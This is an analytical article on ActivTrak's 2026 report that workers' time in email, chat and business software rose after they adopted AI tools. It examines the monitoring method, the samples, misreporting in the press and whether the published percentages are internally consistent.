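# ActivTrak's 2026 finding that AI adoption intensifies work

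## What was reported in March 2026

On 11 March 2026 ActivTrak, an employee monitoring software company in Austin, Texas, reported that employees spent more time in every category of work software it measured after they began using AI. The finding appeared in its fifth annual *State of the Workplace* report. The *Wall Street Journal* covered it the same day under the headline "AI Isn't Lightening Workloads. It's Making Them More Intense." "AI" here means the tools that people open at work, mainly ChatGPT. Employees spent 27 times as many hours in ChatGPT as in the programming tool Cursor, which ranked second.

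News reports cited the size of the increases, which ActivTrak's press release, *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), put at 27% to 346%, depending on the category. Time in email rose 104%, time in chat and messaging 145%, and time in business management tools 94%. These figures come from a subset of 10,584 users at 376 companies, whose activity ActivTrak compared for the 180 days before and the 180 days after they adopted AI. Most of the report's other figures come from the full sample of 163,638 employees at 1,111 organizations between January 2023 and December 2025. In that sample, AI users' daily focus time, meaning work on a single task without interruptions or collaboration, fell by 9%, or 23 minutes, while that of non-users hardly changed. This finding also made the headlines.

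### The company and its customers

ActivTrak's software runs on employees' computers and logs what they do there. Managers see on a dashboard which applications and websites someone used, for how long, and when the workday began and ended. TechRadar's *ActivTrak employee monitoring software*, an independent review, says the program "essentially works as spyware" because it has no taskbar icon and does not appear in the list of installed programs. The review also lists screenshots and, as a paid extra, video playback of what employees do. ActivTrak's product page, *Employee monitoring software*, says the software does not log keystrokes or do any video or camera monitoring.

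ActivTrak says more than 9,500 organizations use its product. The company pitches it to managers of customer service, sales, project and IT teams as a way to find out where remote staff get the most done, which software licences nobody uses, or whether a team is overloaded.

Lately ActivTrak has also been selling measurement of AI's impact on work, and on its *About Us* page it calls itself "The Work Intelligence Company". The March report describes an "AI measurement gap" between how widely companies have adopted AI and how little they know about its effects, and ActivTrak charges companies to close that gap. The head of the Productivity Lab, the research division that produced the report, is also the company's chief customer officer. The same company collected the data, chose the categories and wrote the conclusions, and it had a product to promote. That doesn't make the numbers wrong,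 and a finding that AI freed up hours would also have given employers a reason to measure.

### How the finding spread

The *Journal* article did the most to make the finding known. *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever*, Landymore's piece for the technology site Futurism, says the newspaper described the study as one of the biggest so far on how AI affects work habits. ActivTrak's release had referred to the "speed, density and complexity" of work. The *Journal* wrote that AI had "intensified activity across nearly every category", in a passage quoted in Newport's *Why Hasn’t AI Made Work Easier?*, and "intense" became the commonly used word. ActivTrak's list of press coverage includes Bloomberg, *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Inc.* in the two days after the *Journal* article, and *TIME* on 19 March.

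Some reports went further than the data. Landymore's headline says AI is "forcing" people to work harder, although ActivTrak did not measure how hard anyone worked or who was making them do it. Small (2026), in *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier*, told readers of *Entrepreneur* that the findings pointed to possible cognitive overload, burnout and declining work quality. That warning seems to have come from Aruna Ranganathan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who had led a separate study and whom the *Journal* interviewed for its article. Landymore attributes nearly the same words to her. In ActivTrak's own data, the share of employees classed as at risk of burnout fell by 22% over the three years, to 5%. ActivTrak bases that classification on hours alone, counting people who spend more than three quarters of the year well above their employer's daily target. The trade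 press was sometimes more careful. Williams (2026), in *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads*, distinguished the subset from the full sample, which others conflated.

### The expectation and the explanation

ActivTrak (2026) presented its finding as a correction to what its full report calls a "prevailing assumption" that AI makes the workday lighter, shorter and more manageable, because software takes over repetitive tasks and employees get more done with less effort. Technology executives had encouraged the idea. In *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*, Burleigh (2026) set the report beside a prediction by Eric Yuan, the chief executive of Zoom, that companies would move to a week of three or four days. If a task that took an hour now takes half an hour, the other half hour is free for something else, and people hoped that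 workers would get to keep it.

Gabriela Mauch, who runs the Productivity Lab, told the *Journal* that AI does create efficiency, but "the capacity it frees up immediately gets repurposed into doing other work". Ranganathan told the newspaper that AI makes extra tasks "feel easy and accessible", and that people take them on because they have built up momentum. In her account workers choose the extra work, while Mauch's leaves open whether they choose it or their managers assign it, which matters to anyone who wants to reduce it.

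The explanation is plausible, and many people who have used these tools will recognize it, but ActivTrak's data cannot confirm it. The software automatically logs the minutes a person spends in applications, so its records can show that email time went up. To support Mauch's explanation, they would also have to show that an AI tool had shortened an earlier task and that the person spent the saved minutes on email.

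The report fits Mauch's account only loosely. ActivTrak writes that there is "no evidence that AI frees capacity at this time". That can be reconciled with Mauch's account if she means gross savings and the report means net ones, so that AI saves time but other work takes up all of it. But elsewhere the report describes a growing group of employees whose spare capacity goes to nothing in particular. It puts 23% of the full sample at risk of disengagement, meaning they spend more than three quarters of the year well below their target hours. If freed capacity always went straight into other work, such a group would be hard to explain. These employees may not be the ones who took up AI, or AI may have had nothing to do with their spare time, but the published figures don't show whether either is true.

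### Hours, workload, intensity, output and time saved

Much of the confusion over the finding comes from treating five different quantities as one. An invented example helps to separate them.

A clerk at an insurance company answers customers' complaints by email. She has 18 to answer in an eight-hour day. Each reply takes her 20 minutes, so she writes for six hours and spends the other two having lunch, talking to colleagues and waiting for files. Then her employer gives her an AI tool that drafts the replies, and each one now takes 12 minutes.

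The eight minutes are the *time saved*. Over 18 complaints they add up to 2 hours 24 minutes, and if nothing else changed, she could go home that much earlier. But suppose her manager notices and raises her *workload*, the amount of work she has to do, from 18 complaints a day to 32. She now writes for 6 hours 24 minutes, cuts her lunch short and leaves a quarter of an hour early, so her *hours* have fallen from 8 to 7¾. Her *work intensity*, the effort or activity packed into each of those hours, has risen, even though the tool still saves eight minutes a reply as its maker promised. Writing now fills 83% of her day instead of 75%, and a new customer needs her attention every 12 minutes instead of every 20.

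Her *output* depends on what the replies achieve. If they satisfy the customers, she settles 32 complaints a day, up from 18. But if the drafts are vague and 14 of her 32 emails are second replies to people who wrote back annoyed, she still settles 18 complaints and has a more crowded day. Monitoring software would log 6 hours 24 minutes of email in both cases.

Researchers distinguished working hours from work intensity long before AI. Green (1999), in *It's Been a Hard Day's Night*, a study of working life in Britain, treated the two as separate indicators of work pressure and had to derive changes in effort from workers' survey answers. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, divides intensity into the pace of tasks; their physical, mental and emotional demands; whether people do them one at a time or all at once; how often interruptions come; and how long the gaps between tasks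 last. Software can record some of this, such as how often a person switches windows or how long they work without interruption, but it can't measure whether an hour was draining.

ActivTrak's full sample shows a milder form of the clerk's pattern. Between 2023 and 2025, the average workday, measured from the first activity on a computer to the last, shrank from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes. Productive time, which people spend in applications and sites that count as work, rose by 19 minutes to 6 hours 36 minutes, or from about 71% of the workday to about 76%. ActivTrak's word "denser" describes this fairly, but the report's phrase "more output in less time" does not, because productive time measures activity and would include every one of the clerk's emails to annoyed customers. These averages also can't simply be combined with the before-and-after result, because they cover everyone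 in the full sample, whether or not they used AI, and ActivTrak's before-and-after table doesn't include the length of the workday.

The clerk spends longer in email than she used to, though each reply takes her 40% less time. More time in a category is therefore compatible with large savings on every task inside it, which complicates Burleigh's statement to *Fortune* readers that there was no category of activity in which AI saved users any time. ActivTrak's own claim, "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads", has a related problem, because the company measured time in software and inferred workload from it. Extra hours in email could mean more messages to answer, slower answers to the same messages, or work that used to happen by phone or on paper and now happens on a screen. The first is probably the most natural reading of an increase as large as 104%, but the records don't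 rule out the others.

### Evidence that bears on the claim

Activity records capture only part of people's work, so the claim that AI intensifies work has to be checked against other kinds of evidence. ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), published at the end of October, covered 9,140 knowledge workers, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). It compares working hours, which the before-and-after table doesn't include. But people who take up AI may have been busier or more ambitious to begin with, a problem called selection. Researchers usually address this with experiments, in which they give an AI tool to some workers and withhold it from others, ideally at random, so that any later difference between the groups is hard to attribute to who chose to use it.

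Finding out what people do with the time they save requires watching them or asking them. Ranganathan's study, which came out a month before ActivTrak's report, is the best-known fieldwork of this sort. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*, summarized it as a warning that AI makes workers more productive and may also be burning them out. Surveys reach far more people but rely on what they remember and are willing to say, and their results can differ considerably from ActivTrak's. In November 2026, Gallup published a survey in which frequent AI users said they now spend less time searching and writing. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reported that most of them had noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort, which is hard to reconcile with a 145% rise in chat and messaging.

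Employment records and time diaries, in which people write down how they spent a whole day, cover working hours across an economy, including work not done on a company computer. They are better for measuring changes in the length of the working week, but they contain little information about how much work people did in that time.

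## How ActivTrak's before-and-after study was done

ActivTrak's own figures in the March report, except those from a customer survey, come from logs on work computers. A program on each computer, called an agent, tracks the active window, which is the one the person is typing or clicking in. When someone moves from Outlook to Excel, the agent ends the Outlook entry and starts one for Excel. Each entry contains a start time, a duration and the program's name, according to ActivTrak's list of the data it collects. Entries include window titles and full web addresses only with certain paid options.

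### Turning a day into minutes

ActivTrak's software can't detect whether a person who has stopped typing is reading or has left the room, so it uses a timer. By default, the first two minutes without input count as active time and the next three as passive time, according to ActivTrak's *Glossary*. Anything beyond five minutes is inactive time, which isn't counted. Employers can change these limits.

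Suppose an accountant answers email in Outlook from 9:00 to 9:20, uses Slack until 9:25, and then works in a spreadsheet until 9:40, when she goes for coffee and leaves it open. She comes back at 9:55 and spends five minutes asking ChatGPT about a tax rule. The software logs 20 minutes of email, 5 of chat, 20 of spreadsheet work (including the first 5 minutes of her coffee break), 5 of AI and 10 of inactivity.

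Someone who leaves the desk eight times a day can gain up to 40 minutes this way, all credited to whatever was on the screen. ActivTrak also undercounts work away from the computer, recording an hour spent reading a printed contract as five minutes at most. It records phone calls and in-person meetings only if the employer connects a calendar, and then adds them to a separate measure, work time. The report uses productive time, which covers only screen activity. Much of this error should cancel when ActivTrak compares the same person in two periods, if their habits away from the keyboard stay the same.

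ActivTrak used to double-count activity when someone worked on two computers at once. Since June 2024, it has trimmed overlapping entries so that only the latest activity counts, and it applies this correction to older records too. The change therefore shouldn't have caused a break in the middle of the three-year data.

### How applications get their labels

ActivTrak counts minutes in Outlook as "time in email" because a person or a rule has put Outlook in the email category. Each application or website can also be labeled productive or unproductive. ActivTrak counts time in anything without either label as non-business time.

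ActivTrak's *Activity Classification*, a help page for administrators, says the company's automatic system labels over 90% of activity time, using anonymized customer data and information about roles and industries. An employer can change these labels for the whole company or for one team, for example by marking Facebook as productive for marketing staff and unproductive for engineers. An employer can also set the software to ignore a program, and a person using that program then appears to be offline.

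Time is judged "productive" based on the program and who uses it, so half an hour spent discussing lunch plans in Slack counts as productive.

When an administrator changes a program's label by hand, the change applies to past as well as future use, so relabelling a program halfway through a before-and-after study creates no artificial jump. A jump can still appear if staff switch to a different program for the same work. If a company replaced a home-made invoicing system that nobody had categorized with a well-known accounting package, its staff would seem to have just started doing business management work.

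ActivTrak also splits productive time into three parts according to how people use their programs. Collaboration time is, by default, time in meeting, chat and messaging software. Multitasking time is rapid switching between productive applications, though ActivTrak doesn't state how rapid. Focus time is time spent on a single task, which in practice means a single application. Email isn't one of the default collaboration categories, so an hour spent only on clearing an inbox counts as focus time. Newport read the fall in focus time as a fall in "deep work", but he probably wouldn't count an hour of email as deep work.

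### The four data sets

ActivTrak (2026) lists four data sets, A to D, in a methodology table at the end of the full report.

| Data set | Companies | People | What rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full sample | 1,111 | 163,638 | Everything not marked otherwise, including the shorter workday, productive time, focus time and burnout risk |
| B, before-and-after subset | 376 | 10,584 | Changes in email, chat and other work categories after AI adoption |
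| C, customer survey | 164 | Not stated | Answers about how companies use AI and whether they measure its effects |
| D, location subset | 401 | 130,177 | Comparisons of remote, hybrid and office work |

Set B, the source of the category increases, has about 6.5% as many people as set A but draws on a third of the companies. It therefore averages only 28 people per company, compared with 147 in the full sample. Either these companies were small or only a few people at each one met the conditions.

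ActivTrak says in its *Brand FAQ* that it has more than a million users at over 9,500 organizations. The March report's full sample covers fewer than one in six of those users and about one in nine of the organizations, and ActivTrak doesn't explain how it picked them. Everyone in the data also works for an employer that chose to monitor its staff.

### Hours per person

The 443 million hours average about 2,700 for each of the 163,638 people, far too few to cover three years of each person's life.

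Employees averaged 6 hours 36 minutes of productive time a day in 2025, which ActivTrak puts at 95% of their screen time, so they spent just under seven hours a day on screen. At seven hours a day, the average of 2,700 hours per person is about 386 days. The years 2023 to 2025 contained 783 weekdays, or around 700 after holidays and leave, so the average person appears in the records for roughly half of the period.

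Some of the shortfall could come from part-time staff who work full days but fewer of them. Most of it probably arose because the monitored population changed, as people joined and left their employers and employers started and stopped using ActivTrak. If so, the 2025 average covers a partly different group of people from the 2023 average, and a change between the two years can reflect who was monitored as well as how they worked. ActivTrak doesn't say how many of the 163,638 people were monitored throughout.

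The before-and-after subset follows the same people across the two periods. If everyone in it has complete records for both, turnover can't have produced the increases.

### Before and after adoption

ActivTrak compared each person with their own earlier self, using the 180 days before and after the date that person adopted AI. If one paralegal at a law firm adopted AI in October 2023 and another in May 2025, the 180 days would be counted from a different date for each.

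The study compares workers before and after they first used AI, not employers before and after they brought it in. A company that bought ChatGPT licences for everybody in January could have staff who first used them in January, in August or never. The "before" periods also aren't free of AI's influence, because a paralegal who first used AI in 2025 may already have spent months reading emails that colleagues had drafted with it.

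Because people adopted AI on different dates, it is harder for a single event to explain the result. If everyone had adopted it in the same week, a reorganization or a new version of Outlook that week could have accounted for the change. With different dates, such an event falls before adoption for some people and after it for others. The same is true of seasons, which matter because the 180 days before adoption and the 180 days after it cover different months. Different dates don't correct for a steady trend, because everyone's "after" period is later than their "before" period.

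The records run from January 2023 to December 2025, so a person with 180 full calendar days on each side must have adopted AI between the end of June 2023 and early July 2025. This excludes anyone who was already using ChatGPT when the records began, because they have no "before" period, and anyone who started in the autumn of 2025, because their "after" period is too short.

The study probably missed some of the AI that people used. When ActivTrak (2026) launched an add-on called AI Insights at the end of May, more than two months after the report, its release notes still listed the measurement of AI features inside other programs, such as Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Gemini in Google Workspace, as "coming soon". An employee who drafted replies with Copilot inside Outlook throughout 2024 would presumably have been recorded as just using Outlook. If that person opened ChatGPT in January 2025,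 the software would have counted them as a new AI user and included half a year of AI-assisted email in the "before" period.

ActivTrak has since added some detection of these embedded features, but only on supported websites and Windows computers. The records should be better for separate tools such as ChatGPT. ActivTrak claims that its automatic labelling correctly identifies more than 90% of AI tools and websites.

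### How news reports merged the two samples

ActivTrak followed 10,584 people from before they used AI until after, but many readers came away believing it had followed some 164,000, more than fifteen times as many. Landymore wrote in Futurism that the company had analyzed the activity of over 164,000 workers, "examining their activity 180 days before and after" they started using AI. Newport gave the same number, but he was right about the method, which he said made the study notable because it tracked individual users before and after adoption.

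Both writers relied on the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, and ActivTrak's press release had made the mistake easy. The release opens with the 443 million hours and the 163,638 employees, then gives the increases in email and chat, first for "work applications" in general and later for "AI users". The subset of 10,584 appears only in a footnote, below the standard paragraphs about the company. ActivTrak's blog post *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) gives the subset in the same paragraph as the increases.

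The error took several forms. Small attributed the category increases to "an analysis of 164,000 workers" without mentioning the two periods. ForkLog's *Study Reveals Increased Workload Following AI Adoption* said the study compared the 164,000 workers six months before and after "the introduction of AI tools", which suggests that employers introduced them. In August, Fortune (2026) still cited the 443 million hours as the source of the finding that email and messaging had doubled.

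Burleigh, also writing for *Fortune*, reported the 10,584 figure correctly but made a mistake about focus. She wrote that employees had sacrificed concentration to fit in the extra routine work, and cited a 9% fall in the length of the average focused session. That figure compares everyone monitored in 2023 with everyone monitored in 2025, whether or not they used AI. It is easy to confuse with the report's 9% fall in AI users' daily focus time, which ActivTrak also lists under the full sample. Neither figure comes from the before-and-after table.

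ActivTrak's before-and-after result covers 10,584 workers, a large sample for workplace research. But they are a small share of the 164,000 workers at 1,111 companies that ActivTrak cites, and they were selected using conditions it hasn't published. The larger figures could lead readers to think the result describes a cross-section of office staff.

### What ActivTrak did not disclose

The most basic missing detail is how ActivTrak decided when someone had adopted AI. Suppose a salesperson tries ChatGPT once in March 2024, then doesn't use it again until January 2025, when they start using it every day. If adoption means first use, the 180 days "after AI" contain almost no AI use. If it means regular use, the before and after windows shift ten months later and measure something quite different. Cases like this may be common. Among AI users in the full sample, 9% used it in only one month,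 and the largest group, 57%, spent less than 1% of their hours in AI tools, which is less than about four minutes of a seven-hour day.

ActivTrak's newer product, AI Insights, has such a rule. Its dashboards count everyone with any recorded AI activity in the chosen period as an AI user. Users are "regular" if they use AI on at least half of their workdays and "sporadic" if they use it on fewer. ActivTrak warns that the dashboards won't reflect actual AI use if a customer hasn't classified its AI tools correctly. The company doesn't say whether the March study worked the same way.

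It is also unclear how ActivTrak narrowed 163,638 people to 10,584. ActivTrak says that 80% of employees use AI and that 39% of AI users have 13 or more consecutive months of use. If the 80% share held across the full sample, around 130,000 people would be AI users, and about 50,000 of them would have a long enough "after" period. That is nearly five times the size of the subset. Many of them would be excluded because they had no "before" period, since 53% of employees were already using AI two years earlier. Others may not have been monitored for long enough.

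The 360 days could be calendar days or days of recorded work. A stretch of 360 calendar days contains about 257 weekdays, or 1,800 hours at the screen, compared with an average of 2,700 in the full sample. Recorded workdays would mean about 2,520 hours, and far fewer people would qualify. ActivTrak may also have applied other filters, such as a minimum amount of AI use. The only clue in its report about who the adopters were is the sentence "High-performing employees are adopting it and doing more." If that describes the subset, these weren't typical employees.

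ActivTrak reports the change in focus time as both a percentage and an amount, 9% and 23 minutes, which implies that AI users started from roughly four and a quarter hours a day. For email it reports only the percentage, a 104% increase. That could mean a rise from 10 minutes a day to about 20, which a person might not notice, or from an hour to just over two.

The percentages could also mean different things depending on how ActivTrak averaged them. If one person goes from 2 minutes of chat a day to 8, a rise of 300%, and another stays at 60 minutes, the average of their percentage changes is 150%. But their combined time rises only about 10%, from 62 minutes to 68. Both calculations are correct, but the first can produce very large percentages when some people start from almost nothing. Knowing which one ActivTrak used would therefore help in interpreting the report's largest increase,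 346%.

Incomplete records raise a similar doubt. If ActivTrak compared totals for each period instead of daily averages, and some people had been monitored for only 90 of the 180 days before adoption, their recorded time in every category would double even if they worked the same way. Collaboration time rose only 5% in the same table, which is evidence against an error that inflated every category equally. ActivTrak could have settled the matter by stating whether the records were complete.

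ActivTrak published no margins of error, medians or measures of how much people differed. With more than ten thousand people, chance alone is unlikely to explain a doubling, even though colleagues at the same company tend to change together. The missing information about variation matters more, because a 104% average increase in email time could mean that nearly everyone's time doubled, or that a minority's rose several times over while most people's stayed about the same. An employer would respond very differently to those two situations.

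ActivTrak also did not publish category results for similar people who had not adopted AI. The report includes non-users when it discusses focus time and healthy working patterns, but its before-and-after table has no column for them. ActivTrak has the means to add one, since it sells a feature called Impact Analysis that can compare two groups of employees as well as one group at two points in time. For each adopter, the company could have looked for someone in a similar job who wasn't using AI and measured that person's email over the same 360 days. Non-users were becoming scarce by the end of 2025, but in 2023 they still made up nearly half of the workforce ActivTrak monitored.

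## The rise in email, chat and business-software time

After people in the before-and-after subset adopted AI, they spent 104% more time in email, 145% more in chat and messaging applications, and 94% more in business management tools. ActivTrak also lists a 5% rise in collaboration time. It reports increases of 27% to 346% across "every measured work category" and lists "None" for "Activities with a decrease".

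The report contains no other before-and-after results. It doesn't list the categories or identify the one that rose by 346%. That category is probably not AI tools, since Altemus (2026) describes the increases as time spent on "other activities" in *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption*, a post on ActivTrak's blog. In its press release, ActivTrak (2026) wrote both "nearly every category measured" and "every measured work category". The table in the full report supports the second.

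Business management tools are the least familiar of the three named categories. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a passage that Newport quotes, gave "human-resources or accounting software" as examples. Most employees use such programs for paperwork, such as approving leave or claiming expenses, but payroll clerks use them for their main work. ActivTrak lets managers mark some categories as "core" to a team's work, and gives HR systems and expense reporting as examples of non-core activity for a software developer. The before-and-after results don't separate core from non-core use, so the 94% rise could be extra paperwork or more of the work that people were hired to do. Employers can also add and rename categories and move programs between them, so "business management" may not cover the same programs at all 376 companies.

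Burleigh described the software categories as "every job responsibility" and email as "grunt work". A site engineer's responsibilities include walking around building sites, which no software category covers. When a lawyer advises a client by email, writing that email is the work the client pays for.

### What an extra hour in email can mean

Suppose a property manager's recorded email time rises from one hour a day to two after she starts using AI. She may be handling more messages, either because drafting is easier and she now writes to tenants she wouldn't have contacted before, or because the tenants use ChatGPT too and send her more complaints. Or she may be answering the same 20 messages but spending six minutes on each instead of three, because she has to correct the drafts.

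She may also switch to her Outlook inbox and do nothing there while ChatGPT summarizes a lease. Or she may use AI inside Outlook, asking Copilot to explain a 40-page building survey attached to a message. ActivTrak's software would presumably have logged that as email too. All of these cases can produce the same two hours in the records.

When someone leaves an email window open and steps away, ActivTrak by default counts up to five minutes of each absence as email. The company explains this limit on its help page *Active Time and Passive Time*, acknowledging that it "cannot determine exactly what they are doing" when people stop using the keyboard and mouse.

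An employer can remove that limit. If the property manager leaves Outlook open during three 20-minute breaks a day, the default setting adds 15 minutes to her recorded email time, while having no limit adds an hour. Changing this setting affects only later records, unlike changing a program's label. An employer that removed the limit between her two periods would therefore have added 45 minutes a day to her recorded email time even if her work stayed the same. Probably too few of the 376 companies did this at the right time to move the average much, but a manager looking at one team's dashboard should check whether the setting changed.

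Another default setting could make fragmented work look longer than concentrated work. ActivTrak stops collecting active time after 60 minutes on a single activity, so it may undercount a morning spent writing in one document, but not one in which the writer checks email every ten minutes. This limit can't explain much either, because the average focused session in the full sample lasts 13 minutes.

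The property manager's employer would have to count signed leases or finished repairs to find out whether she got more done. ActivTrak's staff have nevertheless drawn conclusions about output from recorded time. Altemus wrote that high-performing employees are "increasing output" with AI, and ActivTrak summarized the report as "Output is up".

Time spent in work software is a rough guide to how much someone has done, provided an hour of work produces about as much as it did before. Under that condition, someone who spends six hours in the software has usually done more than a colleague in the same job who spent two. But AI tools are sold on the promise of changing how much an hour produces. If the property manager's tool halves the time she needs for each reply, two hours of email could contain four times as many replies as one hour did before. If the drafts need a lot of correcting, two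 hours could contain the same number of replies as one hour did before.

### Starting minutes

The table below applies ActivTrak's percentages to two invented starting points, 10 minutes and 60 minutes a day.

| Category | Published change | After starting at 10 minutes | After starting at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | +104% | 20 minutes | 2 h 2 min |
| Chat and messaging | +145% | 25 minutes | 2 h 27 min |
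| Business management | +94% | 19 minutes | 1 h 56 min |
| Smallest increase | +27% | 13 minutes | 1 h 16 min |
| Largest increase | +346% | 45 minutes | 4 h 28 min |

If people started with 10 minutes a day in each of email, chat and business management software, the increases would add 34 minutes a day, which some would hardly notice, especially if spread over short visits to the inbox. If they started with an hour in each, the increases would add 3 hours 26 minutes, bringing the total to 6 hours 26 minutes. The average productive day in the full sample was 6 hours 36 minutes in 2025, so that would leave ten minutes for all other work.

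An hour in each is therefore too much for a typical employee. Collaboration time, which includes chat, averaged 52 minutes a day across ActivTrak's full sample in 2025. If the people in the subset were similar, they spent at most 52 minutes a day on chat after adoption, and so at most 21 minutes before it. The category that rose by 346% probably started small too, because even half an hour would have grown to 2 hours 14 minutes.

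ActivTrak's software records the minutes spent in each category during the "before" period. Its Category Usage dashboard, included in all plans, shows the time spent in each category and its share of the total. With both figures from that period, readers could convert every percentage into minutes.

### Fitting the increases into a day

The claim that every category rose by at least 27% can be checked against the length of a workday, even without the starting minutes. If the categories together covered all productive time, that time must also have risen by at least 27%. A productive day of 6 hours 36 minutes would grow by at least 1 hour 47 minutes, to 8 hours 23 minutes. The average workday in the full sample was 8 hours 44 minutes, which would leave at most 21 minutes for lunch, breaks, phone calls and conversations with colleagues.

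This is a minimum, since the three named categories rose by far more than 27%. Even if collaboration is counted as a separate part of the day that rose by only 5%, the total increase is still about 1 hour 35 minutes. Giving up personal browsing could not have freed that much time, because productive time already made up 95% of screen time, leaving only about 21 minutes for anything else. People would have had to work longer days or spend less time away from the screen.

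The full sample's average productive time rose by only 19 minutes between 2023 and 2025, but that doesn't rule out an increase of 1 hour 47 minutes for each new AI user. About half of those employees already used AI in 2023 and a fifth still didn't in 2025, so the share of users grew by only 27 percentage points. If each new user had added 1 hour 47 minutes, the overall average would have risen by about 29 minutes. The monitored population changed too much for the 10-minute difference to settle the question.

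The split of productive time between focus, collaboration and multitasking raises a bigger difficulty. If collaboration hardly grew, nearly all the extra productive time must have gone into focus and multitasking, but AI users' focus time fell by 23 minutes in the full sample. If it fell as much in the subset, multitasking would have had to rise by nearly two hours a day. Across the full sample, multitasking averaged 1 hour 33 minutes in 2025, up only ten minutes from 2023.

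ActivTrak's *Insights Data Glossary* defines an "attention shift", by default, as moving between more than two applications or sites within a minute, for example from email to PowerPoint to Slack. The software then counts up to three further minutes as multitasking. Copying text from ChatGPT into an email while checking a spreadsheet would qualify, so people who work with AI could build up multitasking time quickly, though two extra hours a day is a lot.

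The simplest explanation is that the measured categories didn't cover the whole day. If they covered only an hour of it, a 27% rise would be about 16 minutes. ActivTrak's phrase "every measured work category" is consistent with this. The company names only three categories, so the others may or may not have included word processing, spreadsheets, design and programming.

If ActivTrak didn't measure time in programs like Word, its finding that no category decreased is weaker than it seems. A marketing assistant who used to spend two hours a day in Word might now spend one, because ChatGPT writes her first drafts, and use the other hour to answer email. ActivTrak would report that her email time had gone up and that nothing had gone down. ActivTrak concludes that AI is "an additional productivity layer, not a substitute for existing work", but whether the data support this depends on whether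 the measured categories would show a drop in existing work.

Small starting values would also make the increases fit, and so would averaging each person's percentage change instead of comparing combined minutes.

The remaining possibility is that people's total recorded time really rose by a large amount. ActivTrak's interpretation requires some increase, though it could be far less than 1 hour 47 minutes. People may have worked longer, skipped breaks, or moved work from paper and the telephone to the screen. Such a rise would not show that AI caused it, and in some experiments with AI tools, people spent less time in email. The near-doubling of time in business management tools is the hardest result to attribute to AI. AI could lead people to write more emails, but there is no obvious reason it would make them spend twice as long on payroll and leave requests. Large increases in such different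 kinds of software raise the suspicion of a general rise in recorded time, whatever its cause.

### Chat rose 145% and collaboration 5%

ActivTrak defines collaboration as chat and meeting software. If chat grew by 145% and collaboration as a whole grew by only 5%, either chat must have been a very small part of collaboration or meetings must have shrunk.

The relation is simple to write down. Let *s* be chat's share of collaboration time before adoption and *m* the change in meeting time. Then

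1.45*s* + *m*(1 − *s*) = 0.05.

If meeting time stayed the same, *m* is zero and *s* is 0.05 divided by 1.45, or 3.4%. If meeting time grew, chat's share was even smaller. In an average of 52 minutes of collaboration a day, 3.4% is less than two minutes of chat, which would have grown to a little over four. That is possible, but it seems very low for office workers who use Slack or Microsoft Teams, and an increase of less than three minutes a day is small.

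If meeting software was one of the measured categories, meeting time rose by at least 27%. Chat time rose by 145%, so the two combined must have risen by at least 27%, but ActivTrak reports 5%. The three figures therefore can't all describe changes in the combined minutes of the same people under the same definitions.

Meeting time may have fallen without being measured as its own category. If chat had made up a fifth of collaboration time, meetings would have had to shrink by 30%. Many employees would welcome that trade, and it would make the 145% rise in chat time much less worrying. But this explanation works only if chat started at no more than 43% of collaboration time, and even 43% would require online meetings to have stopped altogether.

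Switching software could produce the same pattern without any change in behaviour. Teams handles both chat and video calls, but on ActivTrak's classification page an administrator chooses only one category for each application. If a company classifies Teams as chat and then moves its meetings from Zoom to Teams, the records show less meeting time and more chat time.

The definition of collaboration can also vary, because ActivTrak lets each customer choose which categories count towards it. If a company leaves out chat, more time in chat would not change its collaboration figure. Including email would make the conflict worse, since email time doubled. ActivTrak's *ISMG Podcast Interview*, a blog post about an interview with Gabriela Mauch, presents the 104% rise in email and "145% more chat sessions" as growth in collaboration time. But the standard definition doesn't include email, and the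 report describes minutes of chat, not sessions. The post doesn't mention the 5% figure.

ActivTrak may also have calculated the rows in different ways. Its Category Usage dashboard shows total time per category, while its Insights dashboards can show collaboration as average hours per day. Incomplete records from before adoption would inflate the increases in category totals but hardly change a daily average. If the table mixes the two measures, the 5% rise is no longer evidence against incomplete records, which would also explain why no category fell.

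Averaging individual percentages could explain how the figures fit together, even if the records are complete and the definition didn't change. In the invented example below, a designer spends most of her collaboration time in meetings and an IT technician spends most of his in chat.

| Minutes per day | Chat | Meetings | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 1 → 4 (+300%) | 29 → 29 (0%) | 30 → 33 (+10%) |
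| IT technician | 20 → 18 (−10%) | 3 → 5 (+67%) | 23 → 23 (0%) |
| Average of the two percentages | +145% | +33% | +5% |
| Change in combined minutes | 21 → 22 (+5%) | 32 → 34 (+6%) | 53 → 56 (+6%) |

The pair's averages match ActivTrak's published figures for chat and collaboration, and meetings rise by more than the required 27%. Chat made up 40% of the pair's collaboration time beforehand, so the 3.4% limit doesn't apply if ActivTrak averaged percentages. In that case, the 145% could be correct but a poor measure of how much longer people spent in chat, since this pair's combined chat time rose by one minute a day.

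## Trends across all monitored employees from 2023 to 2025

The changes in the full sample are much smaller than the before-and-after increases. No weekday measure moved by as much as 20 minutes.

| Daily average | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 8 h 53 min | 8 h 44 min | −9 min (−2%) |
| Productive time | 6 h 17 min | 6 h 36 min | +19 min (+5%) |
| Collaboration | 39 min | 52 min | +13 min (+34%) |
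| Multitasking | 1 h 23 min | 1 h 33 min | +10 min (+12%) |
| Focus time | 4 h 15 min | 4 h 11 min | −4 min (−2%) |
| Focus efficiency | 63% | 60% | −3 points |
| Saturday productive time, among people working that day | 3 h 10 min | 4 h 37 min | +1 h 27 min (+46%) |
| Sunday productive time, among people working that day | 2 h 30 min | 3 h 58 min | +1 h 28 min (+58%) |

Some of the values for collaboration, multitasking and focus time come from adding and subtracting the changes that ActivTrak published.

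Focus efficiency, the share of screen time that people spend on a single task, fell to a "three-year low" mainly because people spent about 20 minutes more a day at their screens. Nearly all of the extra time went to meetings, chat and multitasking. Focused time fell by only 4 minutes a day, out of more than four hours.

### Why ActivTrak calls the work denser

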